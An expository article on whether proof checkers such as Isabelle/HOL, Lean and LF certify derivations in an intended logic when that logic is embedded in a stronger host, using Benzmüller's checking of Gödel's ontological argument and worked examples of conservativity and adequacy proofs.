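# Checking AI-generated formal proofs: does the proof checker certify a derivation in the intended logic?

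## What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker is a computer program that reads a proof written in a formal language and verifies that every step follows by one of a fixed list of rules. It applies the same test whether the proof comes from a mathematician, a search program or an AI model. Its rules belong to one logic, the host logic. People often want to know whether a claim follows in a different logic, the intended logic, which might be a logic of necessity, obligation or time. They then represent the intended logic inside the host, and the checker verifies a proof about the representation. If the host can express more than the intended logic can, the checker may correctly accept a proof that has no counterpart in the intended logic.

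A recent case involves Gödel's ontological argument, which Kurt Gödel sketched in 1970. It derives the existence of a God-like being from axioms about "positive" properties, in a logic with an operator for necessity. Christoph Benzmüller and Dana Scott later checked several versions with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The best-known objection to the argument is that its axioms lead to modal collapse, meaning that whatever is true is necessarily true. In *Proofs Without Nominals*, Benzmüller (2026) applied collapse to the proposition "this is world w", which is true only at the possible world w. Logicians call such a proposition a nominal. By collapse, it is also true at every world that is possible from the standpoint of w, so no world except w is possible from there. Isabelle/HOL correctly accepts this proof, because in its own logic worlds are objects and "this is world w" is an ordinary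 predicate of them. But the modal language of the ontological argument has no word for any particular world, so the nominal cannot be translated into it, and the step that uses the nominal is not a step of the modal logic.

The conclusion in this example is about worlds, which might make an attentive reader suspicious. But Benzmüller also constructs a sentence written entirely in the modal language. The host proves it with the help of a nominal, even though it is false in some models of the modal language, and a reader could not tell this from its wording.

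In July 2026 Benzmüller gave a talk in Berlin on three questions that his work with Scott had left open, and suggested that current AI systems might help settle them. Proofs followed within a day, but nobody circulated them because they appeared to rely on nominals. Benzmüller then worked continuously with Anthropic's Claude to develop a program that searches proofs for nominals, and he settled the three questions again without them.

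### Derivations and models

A formal system consists of a grammar that fixes which strings of symbols count as formulas, a stock of axioms, and rules that lead from formulas to further formulas. A derivation is a finite sequence or tree of steps in which every formula is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. Benzmüller (2025), in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, uses a small system of this kind, in which ⊃ means "if … then" and Greek letters stand for arbitrary formulas. Two of its axiom schemata are

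```
H1:  φ ⊃ (ψ ⊃ φ)
H2:  (φ ⊃ (ψ ⊃ γ)) ⊃ ((φ ⊃ ψ) ⊃ (φ ⊃ γ))
```

and its rule, modus ponens, leads from φ and φ ⊃ ψ to ψ. A derivation of φ ⊃ φ takes five lines:

```
1.  φ ⊃ ((φ ⊃ φ) ⊃ φ)                                   H1
2.  (φ ⊃ ((φ ⊃ φ) ⊃ φ)) ⊃ ((φ ⊃ (φ ⊃ φ)) ⊃ (φ ⊃ φ))     H2
3.  (φ ⊃ (φ ⊃ φ)) ⊃ (φ ⊃ φ)                             from 1 and 2
4.  φ ⊃ (φ ⊃ φ)                                         H1
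5.  φ ⊃ φ                                               from 4 and 3
```

A program can check this by comparing the shapes of formulas, without using their meanings. Line 1 uses H1 with φ ⊃ φ in place of ψ. This is allowed because φ ⊃ φ is a formula of the language, a condition too obvious here to need stating. The condition is no longer obvious once the system is embedded in a richer host, which may allow ψ to be replaced by things that are not formulas of the system.

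Formulas get their meaning from models, which are mathematical structures that give every formula a truth value. A formula is valid if it is true in every model of some stated class. A system is sound for that class if everything it derives is valid, and complete if it derives everything valid. We can treat "valid" and "derivable" as interchangeable only after both properties have been proved, and for some logics no such proof exists. The logic of Isabelle/HOL is an example. Benzmüller notes that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no proof system derives exactly the formulas that are true in all of this logic's standard models. A sound and complete system does exist for a wider class of models introduced by Leon Henkin.

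### Kernels and proof terms

People rarely write out full derivations. Instead, they write a script that calls tactics, which are programs that search for a derivation or compute part of one. Tactics can be long and complicated, and they can have bugs. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) repeats J Moore's remark that for years the code of the prover NQTHM was longer than all the proofs anyone had checked with it, so a doubter would have done better to read the proofs. The usual remedy is a kernel, a small part of the proof assistant that checks each finished proof. The verdict then depends on the kernel and not on the reliability of the tactics or of an AI model that writes the script.

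Lean 4 shows most plainly what a kernel does. Its logic is dependent type theory, in which a proposition is a type and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type. "Dependent" means that types can mention values, as the type n < m mentions two numbers. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem exists_larger (n : Nat) :
    ∃ m : Nat, n < m :=
  Exists.intro (n + 1) (Nat.lt_add_one n)
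```

The first two lines state that for every natural number n there is a larger number m. The third line is the proof term, a single expression that encodes the whole derivation. The kernel works out the type of this expression, starting with its innermost parts. `Nat.lt_add_one n` is a library theorem applied to n, and its type is n < n + 1. `Exists.intro` takes a number and a proof that the number has the required property. Here the number is n + 1, and `Nat.lt_add_one n` proves that it is larger than n, so the expression has the type ∃ m, n < m. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, the last step is to compare the inferred type with the type in the theorem's statement. If the two are equal up to computation, the kernel accepts the theorem.

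The term n + 1 is the witness, the term substituted for the quantified variable m. A different proof could use n + 2 or n + 100 without changing the statement, so the only way to find out which witness was used is to look in the proof term. With numbers this hardly matters, since every candidate is a number. In the ontological argument, the witnesses are properties and propositions, and some candidates exist only in the host logic.

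Proof assistants differ in whether they keep the proof term. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes the two designs. A system meets the de Bruijn criterion if it stores the low-level proof in full, so that a small independent program can check it again. A sceptic can write that program and then has to trust only the program and the logic. Robin Milner developed the LCF architecture in the 1970s because stored proofs filled the memory of the computer he used at Stanford, which could address little more than one megabyte. In his design, "theorem" is a protected data type of the programming language. Its only initial values are axioms, and only the inference rules can produce new ones. The system performs every inference step but does not store it.

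Both designs prevent a faulty tactic from proving a non-theorem, provided the kernel is correct. Lean keeps its proof terms by default, while Isabelle, an LCF-style system, records them only on request because recording uses a lot of computing resources. Benzmüller therefore had to rebuild the Isabelle development with recording switched on before he could inspect its proof terms.

Isabelle/HOL's logic is classical higher-order logic (HOL). Every term has a type. One basic type contains the two truth values, and others contain individuals of some sort. For any two types, there is also a type of functions from the first to the second. A property of individuals is a function from individuals to truth values. The notation λx. t denotes the function that takes x to t, so λx. x = a is the property of being identical to a. Quantifiers can range over any type, including properties as well as individuals.

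### Necessity and possible worlds

Modal logic adds to ordinary logic the operators □, read "it is necessary that", and ◇, read "it is possible that", where ◇ abbreviates ¬□¬. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* starts from a weak system called K and builds stronger ones from it. K adds two principles to propositional logic. The rule of necessitation says that if φ is a theorem, so is □φ, and the distribution axiom is □(φ ⊃ ψ) ⊃ (□φ ⊃ □ψ). S4 adds the axioms □φ ⊃ φ and □φ ⊃ □□φ to K, and S5 adds φ ⊃ □◇φ to S4.

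A model for these systems has a set of possible worlds, an accessibility relation between them, and a valuation that fixes which atomic sentences are true at each world. The connectives are evaluated within each world, while □φ is true at w if φ is true at every world accessible from w. Each added axiom corresponds to a condition on accessibility. The axiom □φ ⊃ φ requires every world to be accessible from itself, □φ ⊃ □□φ requires the relation to be transitive, and φ ⊃ □◇φ requires it to be symmetric.

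A model with two worlds is enough to show how the systems differ. Let worlds w and v each be accessible from itself, with v also accessible from w, and the atomic sentence p true at w and false at v.

| Formula | At w | At v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | true | false |
| □p | false | false |
| ◇p | true | false |
| □p ⊃ p | true | true |
| □p ⊃ □□p | true | true |
| p ⊃ □◇p | false | true |
| p ⊃ □p | false | true |

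Accessibility here is reflexive and transitive, so this is a model for S4, and the S4 axioms are true at both worlds. The S5 axiom fails at w because ◇p is false at v. Making w accessible from v turns the structure into a model for S5. Removing w's access to itself instead makes □¬p true at w while ¬p is false there. The axiom □φ ⊃ φ then fails, but the structure is still a model for K, which lacks that axiom.

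The last row is an instance of modal collapse. It fails at w in both the S4 model and the S5 version, so neither logic proves collapse. Deriving it requires Gödel's further axioms. In this model p is true only at w, so it behaves like a nominal for w. This depends on the valuation, since in another model p may be true at both worlds or at neither. No formula of propositional modal logic picks out a single world in every model.

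### One formula, encoded twice

There are two main ways to put p ⊃ □p into HOL. A deep embedding declares formulas as a data type, with one constructor for each clause of the grammar. The formula is then a tree, and a separate recursive definition lays down when a tree is true at a world of a model. A shallow embedding skips the trees and replaces the formula by its truth condition, a function from worlds to truth values:

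```
deep:      Imp (Atom p) (Box (Atom p))
shallow:   λw. p w ⟶ (∀v. R w v ⟶ p v)
```

In the second line, R is the accessibility relation, and ⟶ and ∀ are the host's own "if … then" and "for all". The method is attractive because it replaces the boxed formula with a HOL term about worlds, which ordinary HOL provers can work on directly. Benzmüller ran Isabelle's automatic proof search on 38 true statements about propositional modal logic under each encoding. The search found proofs of 36 with the lightest shallow version and 33 with the deep one.

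The price shows when a statement begins "for every φ". In the deep embedding the variable φ can range over trees, that is, over formulas of the modal language and nothing else. In the shallow one it ranges over functions from worlds to truth values, and λu. u = w is such a function. Suppose a theory contains collapse for every φ. In the shallow embedding the argument about world w then takes three lines:

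```
for every φ and w:    φ w ⟶ (∀v. R w v ⟶ φ v)
put λu. u = w for φ:  w = w ⟶ (∀v. R w v ⟶ v = w)
since w = w:          ∀v. R w v ⟶ v = w
```

When φ ranges over trees, the substitution in the second line can't be made, because no tree stands for "this is world w". The conclusion doesn't follow in any other way either. If we change the valuation in the previous section's S4 model so that every atomic sentence has the same truth value at w and v, then every formula built from these atoms with ¬, ⊃ and □ also has the same value at both worlds, which can be checked one connective at a time. So φ ⊃ □φ is true at both worlds for every formula φ, even though v is accessible from w and distinct from it. The proof about w requires collapse for everything the host can express, which is a stronger assumption than collapse for everything the modal language can express.

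An encoding is conservative if this kind of surplus never lets the host prove a formula that the intended logic does not prove. The shallow method gives conservative encodings of many logics. Benzmüller points out that the embedding is complete for the intended language when the intended logic quantifies only over individuals. Conservativity can fail when the logic also quantifies over propositions and properties, as Gödel's axioms often do.

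### Pollack's two questions

In 1997, Robert Pollack asked how anyone could come to believe Fermat's Last Theorem from computer files said to contain a machine-checked proof. He divided the problem into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the files contain a derivation in the stated formal system. This is a formal question that a machine can answer. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the derived formula means what people say it means. A person has to answer this one, because it involves comparing a formula with an informal statement. Pollack says explicitly that the first question concerns derivability, not truth.

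On the second question, Paulson advises that a reader who trusts the checker can skip the proof and all its lemmas, but needs to read the formal statement, any outstanding assumptions, and every definition on which the statement depends, directly or through other definitions. He considers wrong definitions and statements the most important risk left after a full check, and a greater one outside pure mathematics. He singles out computer security, where in his experience researchers have often formalised models and protocols in dubious ways that favour the result they wanted. Lean's reference manual similarly states that a successful check by Lean's own tools is meaningful if one believes that the formal statement corresponds to its intended informal meaning.

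The first question, "is this a derivation?", is mostly easy to answer for a proof in the host's own logic, but harder when the intended logic is encoded in the host. Pollack recommended three levels: a programming language, a logical framework that someone implements in it, and the logic of interest, which someone else defines in the framework. A checker built this way verifies steps of the framework. Whether a framework proof amounts to a derivation in the logic defined inside it depends on how that logic was set up. With a shallow embedding of modal logic in Isabelle/HOL, the kernel can accept a derivation in HOL that does not amount to a derivation in the modal logic the user had in mind. Most of what follows concerns this problem.

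There is some reason to put nominals under the second question, since "for every φ" means something stronger in the host than in the modal language, and a stronger axiom is a wrong axiom. But Pollack's remedy for that question, reading the statement and its definitions, would not tell a reader whether a given proof had used the extra strength, because the same theorem may have proofs with and without nominals. Benzmüller twice found a proof that relied on a nominal and later replaced it with one that did not, without changing the statement he was proving.

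## When an encoding is faithful

An encoding translates each formula φ of the intended logic into a statement of the host, written ⟦φ⟧. When a checker accepts a proof of ⟦φ⟧, we want to conclude that the intended logic proves φ. Logicians have proved that this inference is valid for many encodings, and their proofs show which features of a host can make it fail.

### Preservation and conservativity

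An encoding has preservation if every derivation in the intended logic has a counterpart in the host, so that the host proves ⟦φ⟧ whenever the intended logic proves φ. It is conservative if the host proves ⟦φ⟧ only when the intended logic proves φ. A faithful encoding has both properties. Each is easy to satisfy alone. Any encoding into a host that proves nothing is conservative, and any encoding into an inconsistent host has preservation, because an inconsistent host proves everything.

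Users of an encoding that lacks preservation tend to notice, because they fail to prove things they know to be theorems. A lack of conservativity is harder to notice, because users see only that the checker accepted a proof.

Paulson's *The Foundation of a Generic Theorem Prover* (1989) defines both properties for Isabelle's underlying framework. The definitions cover derivations from assumptions as well as theorems, and this matters a good deal for a rule such as necessitation, which applies only to theorems. An encoding of a logic L is conservative if, for every host proof of ⟦B⟧ from ⟦A₁⟧, …, ⟦Aₘ⟧, there is an L-derivation of B from A₁, …, Aₘ. It is preserving if the converse holds. Paulson calls a conservative encoding "sound" and a preserving one "complete", which can confuse readers who know these words from the relation between a formal system and its models.

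Preservation is usually easier to prove than conservativity, since it is enough to show that the host can simulate each rule of the intended logic, while a proof of conservativity must cover every derivation the host allows.

### Does a stronger host accept too much?

There is a tempting argument that no strong host can be trusted with a weak logic:

1. The host proves statements that the intended logic cannot prove.
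2. The checker accepts every correct proof in the host.
3. So the checker accepts proofs of encoded formulas that the intended logic cannot prove.

Both premises are true of a modal logic inside Isabelle/HOL or Lean, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The host's extra theorems may all be statements that encode no formula of the intended logic, such as 2 + 2 = 4 in a host with arithmetic. The conclusion needs a further premise, that some proof in the host uses the extra strength and still ends in an encoded formula. This sometimes happens, because the extra theorems can serve as lemmas, but not always. Isabelle's framework has examples of both outcomes.

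The framework is a small higher-order logic that Paulson calls M. It has its own implication ⇒ and its own universal quantifier ⋀. To represent a logic in M, one adds a type of formulas and a predicate "true", and ⟦A⟧ abbreviates true(A). The rules of the logic then become axioms of M. These are the ones for implication:

```
⊃I:   ⋀A B. (⟦A⟧ ⇒ ⟦B⟧) ⇒ ⟦A ⊃ B⟧
⊃E:   ⋀A B. ⟦A ⊃ B⟧ ⇒ ⟦A⟧ ⇒ ⟦B⟧
```

Under the first axiom, if the truth of A implies the truth of B, then A ⊃ B is true. The second axiom is modus ponens. With similar axioms for "and", "or" and falsity, Paulson obtains intuitionistic propositional logic, which does not prove the law of excluded middle, B ∨ ¬B. M can prove that if the double negation rule holds for every formula, then so does excluded middle. Intuitionistic propositional logic can't express this, because it is about a rule and all formulas at once. But M still doesn't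 prove ⟦B ∨ ¬B⟧, so in this case the extra strength doesn't make the encoding unfaithful.

M is itself intuitionistic. Suppose we make it classical by adding Peirce's law for its own implication, ((φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ φ) ⇒ φ, and leave the encoding as it is. The corresponding law for ⊃ holds in every truth table, but the intuitionistic rules don't prove it. The strengthened host does:

```
1.  ⟦(A ⊃ B) ⊃ A⟧                 assumption
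2.  ⟦A⟧ ⇒ ⟦B⟧                     assumption
3.  ⟦A ⊃ B⟧                       from 2 by ⊃I
4.  ⟦A⟧                           from 1 and 3 by ⊃E
5.  (⟦A⟧ ⇒ ⟦B⟧) ⇒ ⟦A⟧             from 2–4
6.  ⟦A⟧                           from 5 by Peirce's law for ⇒
7.  ⟦((A ⊃ B) ⊃ A) ⊃ A⟧           from 1–6 by ⊃I
```

Line 7 is an encoded formula, so the encoding is no longer conservative. The cause is ⊃I, which turns any host implication between ⟦A⟧ and ⟦B⟧ into a formula of the intended logic, however that implication was derived.

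A classical host can still be suitable for intuitionistic logic if the encoding treats derivations as data, as a deep embedding does for formulas, and translates φ into the claim that a derivation of φ exists. Classical reasoning then helps to prove facts about derivations without creating new derivations, provided the host never proves that a derivation exists when none does. So one can't judge a host by its strength alone, because what it proves about encoded formulas also depends on the encoding.

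### Three levels of adequacy

Preservation and conservativity together mean that the host and the intended logic prove the same formulas. This does not yet mean that their proofs correspond. Miller (2023), in *A system of inference based on proof search*, distinguishes three levels at which one proof system can match another:

| Level | What has to match |
| --- | --- |
| Same theorems | A formula has a proof in one system if and only if it has one in the other |
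| Same proofs | Complete proofs in the two systems correspond one to one |
| Same open derivations | Unfinished proofs, including single rules, also correspond one to one |

Natural deduction and the sequent calculus, two styles of proof system that Gerhard Gentzen designed, prove the same intuitionistic theorems with proofs of different shapes. Miller's framework can express both with a single set of rule specifications. Changing a parameter that controls how the framework applies them turns natural deduction proofs into sequent calculus proofs. If we know only that a host proves the right theorems, we can't tell which kind of proof it contains.

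The upper two levels differ less. An encoding might split modus ponens into two host steps, one that pairs the premises and one that draws the conclusion. Complete proofs would still match, but a host proof that stops after the pairing step would correspond to no unfinished derivation in the intended logic.

The level needed depends on what a reader wants to know. If an encoding matches the logic only at the level of theorems, a checked proof of ⟦φ⟧ establishes that φ has a derivation, but the checked proof may not translate any derivation. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether φ is a theorem. Someone who wants to study the argument, for instance to find out what it shows about the properties or propositions it mentions, needs an encoding that matches proofs as well.

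### A worked proof in LF

The Edinburgh Logical Framework, or LF, is a host in which people commonly prove that an encoding has the same proofs as the original logic. LF is a dependent type theory, like Lean's logic, but far smaller, with no built-in numbers, induction or definition by cases. Urban, Cheney and Berghofer (2008), in *Mechanizing the Metatheory of LF*, describe LF's central idea as representing judgments as types and proofs as terms, so that checking a derivation becomes type checking.

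Let the intended logic have atomic formulas p and q, the connective ⊃, and two rules of natural deduction. The introduction rule allows us to conclude φ ⊃ ψ once we have derived ψ from the assumption φ, and it discharges that assumption. The elimination rule is modus ponens. These rules prove the same formulas as modus ponens with the axiom schemata H1 and H2. To encode the logic, we declare a list of typed constants, called a signature:

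```
form  : type
p, q  : form
imp   : form → form → form
true  : form → type
impI  : ΠA:form. ΠB:form. (true A → true B) → true (imp A B)
impE  : ΠA:form. ΠB:form. true (imp A B) → true A → true B
```

The symbol Π marks a function whose result type may depend on its argument. For each formula A there is a type `true A`, and terms of that type stand for derivations of A. Southern (2021), in *A Framework for Reasoning About LF Specifications*, explains that each rule becomes a constant that takes one argument for each schematic variable and one for each premise. Modus ponens has two schematic variables and two premises, so `impE` takes four arguments.

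The encoding function, written enc, leaves p and q alone and sends φ ⊃ ψ to `imp enc(φ) enc(ψ)`. It also translates derivations:

| Step in the derivation | LF term |
| --- | --- |
| Use of an assumption with label u | `u` |
| Introduction of φ ⊃ ψ from a derivation D of ψ, discharging assumption u | `impI enc(φ) enc(ψ) (λu. enc(D))` |
| Elimination, from a derivation D of φ ⊃ ψ and a derivation E of φ | `impE enc(φ) enc(ψ) enc(D) enc(E)` |

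Comparing each row with the signature shows that a derivation of φ always becomes a term of type `true enc(φ)`, which proves preservation. The formula p ⊃ (q ⊃ p), an instance of H1, has this encoded derivation:

```
impI p (imp q p)
     (λu : true p. impI q p (λv : true q. u))
```

It assumes p under the label u and q under the label v, uses u, and then discharges the two assumptions, starting with v.

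For conservativity we have to go from terms to derivations, and there is an obstacle. LF accepts some terms that no derivation translates into, such as

```
(λx : true (imp p p). x) (impI p p (λu : true p. u))
```

This term applies the identity function to a proof of p ⊃ p, a step that natural deduction doesn't have. But LF treats the application of a λ-term as equal to its result, so the term equals `impI p p (λu. u)`, which is the translation of a derivation.

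A term is in canonical form if it contains no λ-term applied to an argument and every part of function type has its λ written out. Every well-typed LF term is equal to exactly one canonical term. The proof below relies on the fact that a canonical term whose type is not a function type consists of a constant or a variable followed by all of its arguments, which are themselves canonical.

A canonical term of type `form` must therefore begin with `p`, `q` or `imp`, because nothing else yields a formula. If it begins with `imp`, its two arguments are also canonical terms of type `form`. So every canonical term of this type encodes exactly one formula.

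Now let M be a canonical term of type `true enc(φ)`, whose free variables stand for assumptions. We read M back into a derivation of φ by induction on its size. M can begin in only three ways:

- M is a variable u. Then the type of u is `true enc(φ)`, so φ is itself one of the assumptions, and the derivation consists of using it.
- M begins with `impI`. Its formula arguments encode some α and β, and φ is α ⊃ β. The remaining argument has a function type, so it has the form λu. N, where N has type `true enc(β)` and may use u as an assumption of α. N is smaller than M, so we can already read it back into a derivation of β from α and the other assumptions. The introduction rule then gives α ⊃ β.
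- M begins with `impE`. Its formula arguments encode α and φ. The last two arguments read back into derivations of α ⊃ φ and of α, and modus ponens gives φ.

This reading undoes the encoding of derivations, so canonical terms and derivations correspond one to one. Conservativity follows because we can compute the canonical form of any LF term of type `true enc(φ)` and read it back as a derivation of φ. The correspondence also covers unfinished derivations if we count each unproved premise as an assumption.

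The argument depends on LF behaving as described, and the proofs of that are long. Type checking in LF needs an algorithm that tests whether terms are equal, and Robert Harper and Frank Pfenning published a pencil-and-paper proof that one such algorithm is correct. The proof takes more than 30 pages and omits many cases. When Urban and colleagues formalised it in Isabelle/HOL, they found a gap in the soundness part, which they closed without changing the theorem. They also ran into complications in an adequacy proof that Harper and Pfenning had sketched, and formalised it only in part. Nobody had seriously doubted these results, and they held up, but a published proof of faithfulness can evidently have gaps that experts miss.

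Canonical forms also matter when translating LF specifications into predicate logic. Southern discusses an earlier translation that drops the dependencies in LF's types. Different LF terms that are not in canonical form can then have the same translation, which makes it impossible to tell which one a translated term represents. Southern also thinks it is unclear what a proof about the translated specification means for LF, and considers it suspect to carry such results back to LF until someone works this out.

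### Exotic terms

The reading back worked because LF has so few functions. If we add a quantifier over numbers to the language, its natural encoding is a constant of type `(nat → form) → form`. The formula ∀n. P(n) becomes this constant applied to the function λn. P n. In LF a canonical function from numbers to formulas is always a formula with gaps in it, and the argument n fills the gaps. We can declare the same type of formulas in Lean, which has many more functions:

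```
inductive Form where
  | q   : Form
  | P   : Nat → Form
  | imp : Form → Form → Form
  | all : (Nat → Form) → Form

def tower : Nat → Form
  | 0     => Form.q
  | n + 1 => Form.imp Form.q (tower n)
```

The function `tower` takes 0 to q, 1 to q ⊃ q, 2 to q ⊃ (q ⊃ q), and so on. Lean therefore accepts `Form.all tower` as an object of type `Form`. But it corresponds to no formula of the intended language, because all instances of an ordinary formula ∀n. A(n) contain the same number of ⊃ symbols, and the number here grows with n. Terms that have the right type but encode nothing are called exotic.

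An exotic term breaks the step where we said that every canonical term of type `form` encodes a formula. If a host proof applies modus ponens with `Form.all tower` in place of α, we cannot translate the proof back into the intended logic, because `Form.all tower` encodes no formula. The host might still prove only the right theorems, but the proof of conservativity would need a different method. A host statement about "every A of type `Form`" would also cover more cases than the same statement does in the intended logic. Nominals enter the ontological argument in a similar way.

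Richer functions between derivations can let the host accept a derivation that the logic does not have. Suppose a logic has the introduction rule for ⊃ but not modus ponens, and its host allows definition by cases and treats the signature as a complete list of ways to build a derivation. The constant `impI` never produces a derivation of an atomic formula p, so a function from `true p` to `true q` has no cases to cover, and the host accepts an empty definition. Applying `impI` to this function gives a "derivation" of p ⊃ q, even when p and q are unrelated atoms. Lean rejects the inductive declaration that would allow this, because `true` would occur on the left of an arrow in the type of an argument to its own constructor.

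This is an instance of a general conflict. McDowell and Miller, in *Reasoning with Higher-Order Abstract Syntax in a Logical Framework*, explain that languages which represent variable binding by the host's own functions have typically lacked induction and case analysis, which are needed to prove things about the encoded system. They use two logics to get both. A small logic contains the encoding, and a second logic with induction contains a description of the small one. The inductive logic can then analyse derivations without adding functions to them. The proof assistant Abella, described in Gacek's *A Framework for Specifying, Prototyping, and Reasoning about Computational Systems* (2009), works this way. A theorem proved in Abella still needs an adequacy argument to connect it to the system its user cares about.

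Exotic terms can come from local names as well as from functions. In a calculus by Andrew Pitts, a term can introduce a name that exists only inside that term. As Cheney (2012) notes in *A Dependent Nominal Type Theory*, the calculus therefore contains a term that stands for a variable but whose name is local to the term. This term matches no expression of the encoded language, which complicates the adequacy proof. Cheney's own calculus also adds names to LF, but it tracks where each name is fresh, and he proves that it is conservative over LF.

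### Paulson's proof for Isabelle

Paulson's proof that M represents intuitionistic propositional logic faithfully is much like the one for LF, but with normal proofs instead of canonical terms. An introduction step in M builds an implication or a universal statement, and an elimination step uses one. A proof is normal if it never introduces a statement and then immediately eliminates it. Along any branch of a normal proof, eliminations first make the statements smaller, and then introductions make them larger. One can also arrange for the smallest statement on each branch to be atomic, meaning it contains none of M's own connectives.

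The statement ⟦B⟧ is atomic in this sense because it abbreviates true(B), and any connectives in B belong to the intended logic. So the branch that ends in ⟦B⟧ contains no introduction steps. Either ⟦B⟧ is an assumption, or the branch starts from one of the axioms that represent the rules of the logic. If it starts from ⊃I, then B has the form C ⊃ D, and the proof contains a smaller proof of ⟦C⟧ ⇒ ⟦D⟧, which assumes ⟦C⟧, derives ⟦D⟧ and discharges the assumption. By induction, the intended logic has a derivation of D from C, and the rule for introducing ⊃ gives C ⊃ D. The other axioms work in the same way. If M had Peirce's law, as in the seven-line proof above, a branch could also reach ⟦B⟧ through that law. The induction would then fail, because no rule of the intended logic would correspond to that step.

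Paulson also gives a quicker argument for conservativity: the added axioms are true and M's rules are sound. He considers the induction better. The quicker argument shows that B is true in the intended models, but showing that B has a derivation requires a separate completeness theorem.

He extends the result to intuitionistic first-order logic by the same method. M can quantify over propositions and over functions of any type, which neither of these logics can do, so his theorems are direct counterexamples to the argument from strength. But the proof leaves out M's rules for equality, for simplicity. Each theorem also covers only one logic, so anyone who represents another logic in M has to prove faithfulness again.

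The paper describes M mathematically, but the program people run is more complicated. For example, Isabelle has type classes, which the published account of its proof terms omitted. *Isabelle's Metalogic* (2021) presents the first complete formalisation of the framework and a verified proof checker. If that checker accepts a proof, the theorem is provable in M as formalised. This narrows the gap between the program and M, but does not establish whether a given set of axioms in M represents a given logic.

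### Assaf's theorem

Paulson's proof and the LF proof both put an arbitrary host proof into a normal form before reading it back. This is a problem in hosts where nobody knows whether normal forms always exist, such as the λΠ-calculus modulo rewriting. This calculus extends LF with user-supplied rewrite rules, and the checker treats two terms as equal if the rules turn one into the other. Users can then encode whole type theories along with their computation. The checker also accepts more terms. For instance, with one suitable rule, a function can take itself as an argument in a way that plain LF forbids.

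Denis Cousineau and Gilles Dowek used this host to encode functional pure type systems, a large family of typed λ-calculi that includes System F, the calculus of constructions and λHOL, a version of higher-order logic. They proved preservation, but they proved conservativity only on the assumption that every computation in the host terminates for the given encoding. Dowek later proved termination for the encodings of λHOL and the calculus of constructions, leaving the general case open. Proving termination for an encoding is at least as hard as proving that the encoded system is consistent, and the assumption is false if the encoded system has computations that run forever.

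*Conservativity of embeddings in the λΠ calculus modulo rewriting* (Ali Assaf, 2015) removes the assumption. It proves that for every type A of the encoded system, if some host term has the translated type of A, then some term of the encoded system has type A. This is conservativity, since types here represent propositions and terms represent proofs. Together with preservation, it establishes the level of same theorems.

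A rather alarming example motivates the theorem. The polymorphic identity function takes any type α and returns the identity function on α. λHOL doesn't allow this function, but a larger, inconsistent system called λU⁻ does. When λHOL is encoded in the rewriting host, the host accepts the function's translation anyway. The function can even appear in a proof of an encoded statement. If nat is a type of λHOL, applying the function to nat gives a host term of type nat → nat, and that type is the translation of a λHOL type.

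In this case the detour is harmless. The application computes to λx:nat. x, the ordinary identity function on nat, which λHOL has anyway. Assaf shows that such detours are always harmless. He adds a single new sort to the encoded system, just enough to give types to functions such as the polymorphic identity, and translates host terms back into the enlarged system. He then proves that any term of the enlarged system whose type belongs to the original system reduces to a term of the original system. A simple induction fails because removing one detour can create others, so he adapts William Tait's method, which strengthens the claim proved by induction. The proof does not require other computations in the host to terminate.

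Assaf also explains why admitting the extra function doesn't bring in the inconsistency of λU⁻. In λU⁻, α can stand for the type of the polymorphic identity, so the function can take its own type as an argument. In the encoding of λHOL, the function exists in the host, but α ranges only over codes for λHOL types. The function's type has no code, so the encoded logic cannot quantify over a collection that includes it.

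This answers the argument from strength better than the example of arithmetic does. The host proves statements outside the encoded language, and its proofs of encoded statements can use objects that the encoded logic forbids. Yet every encoded statement it proves is already provable in the encoded logic. The theorem also covers λU⁻, whose encoding is conservative even though it inherits the inconsistency of λU⁻.

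Assaf's theorem covers only functional pure type systems. He suggests that his method could extend to the calculus of inductive constructions, a richer theory with inductive types, but he doesn't carry this out. Neither his theorem nor Paulson's covers the shallow embedding that Benzmüller used for the ontological argument, so showing that this embedding is conservative would require a separate argument.

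## Rules that hold only for theorems

The necessitation rule derives □A from A, but only if A is a theorem. A theorem is true at every world of every model, including every world accessible from a given one, so □A is a theorem too. If A is only an assumption, it may be true at the current world and false at others. An encoding that drops this restriction is not conservative, and the restriction is easy to drop by accident.

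To encode the modal logic K in LF, we could take the signature for implication from the previous section and add three constants. (A complete signature also needs negation, which plays no part here.)

```
box : form → form
K   : ΠA:form. ΠB:form. true (imp (box (imp A B)) (imp (box A) (box B)))
nec : ΠA:form. true A → true (box A)
```

The constant `nec` takes a proof of A to a proof of □A, which looks like a fair translation of "from a theorem A, infer □A". But `true A` is the type of every proof of A, including a variable that stands for an assumption. The host therefore accepts this proof:

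```
1.  A           assumption u
2.  □A          from 1 by nec
3.  A ⊃ □A      from 1–2 by impI, discharging u
```

The corresponding LF term, `impI A (box A) (λu : true A. nec A u)`, has no undischarged assumptions and works for every formula A.

Line 3 is modal collapse, which is not a theorem of K. The two-world model from the first section refutes it because p is true at w and false at the accessible world v, so p ⊃ □p is false at w.

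Here collapse follows from the encoding alone, without any of Gödel's axioms. The result is just as bad under other readings of □. If □ means "the agent knows that", the host proves that the agent knows every truth. The signature is consistent, so a search for contradictions would not reveal the mistake. In a model whose only world is accessible from itself, □A always has the same truth value as A, and all the rules above are correct.

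The problem shows up in the conservativity proof for LF, which translates a canonical term back into a derivation, one constant at a time. When a term begins with `nec`, its last argument translates into a derivation of some φ, which may depend on assumptions. If it does, K has no rule for deriving □φ from it, so the induction fails.

### Local and global consequence

"ψ follows from φ" can mean two things in modal logic. In the notation of the shallow embedding, where a formula is a function from worlds to truth values, they differ in the placement of a quantifier:

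```
local:    ∀w. (φ w ⟶ ψ w)
global:   (∀w. φ w) ⟶ (∀w. ψ w)
```

ψ is a local consequence of φ if the first line holds in every model, and a global consequence if the second does. Avron, Honsell and colleagues (1997), in *Encoding Modal Logics in Logical Frameworks*, call the two relations truth and validity. Every local consequence is also a global one. The converse fails for p and □p: if p is true at all worlds then so is □p, but p can be true at one world without □p being true there. Assuming p globally amounts to assuming p, □p, □□p and so on locally.

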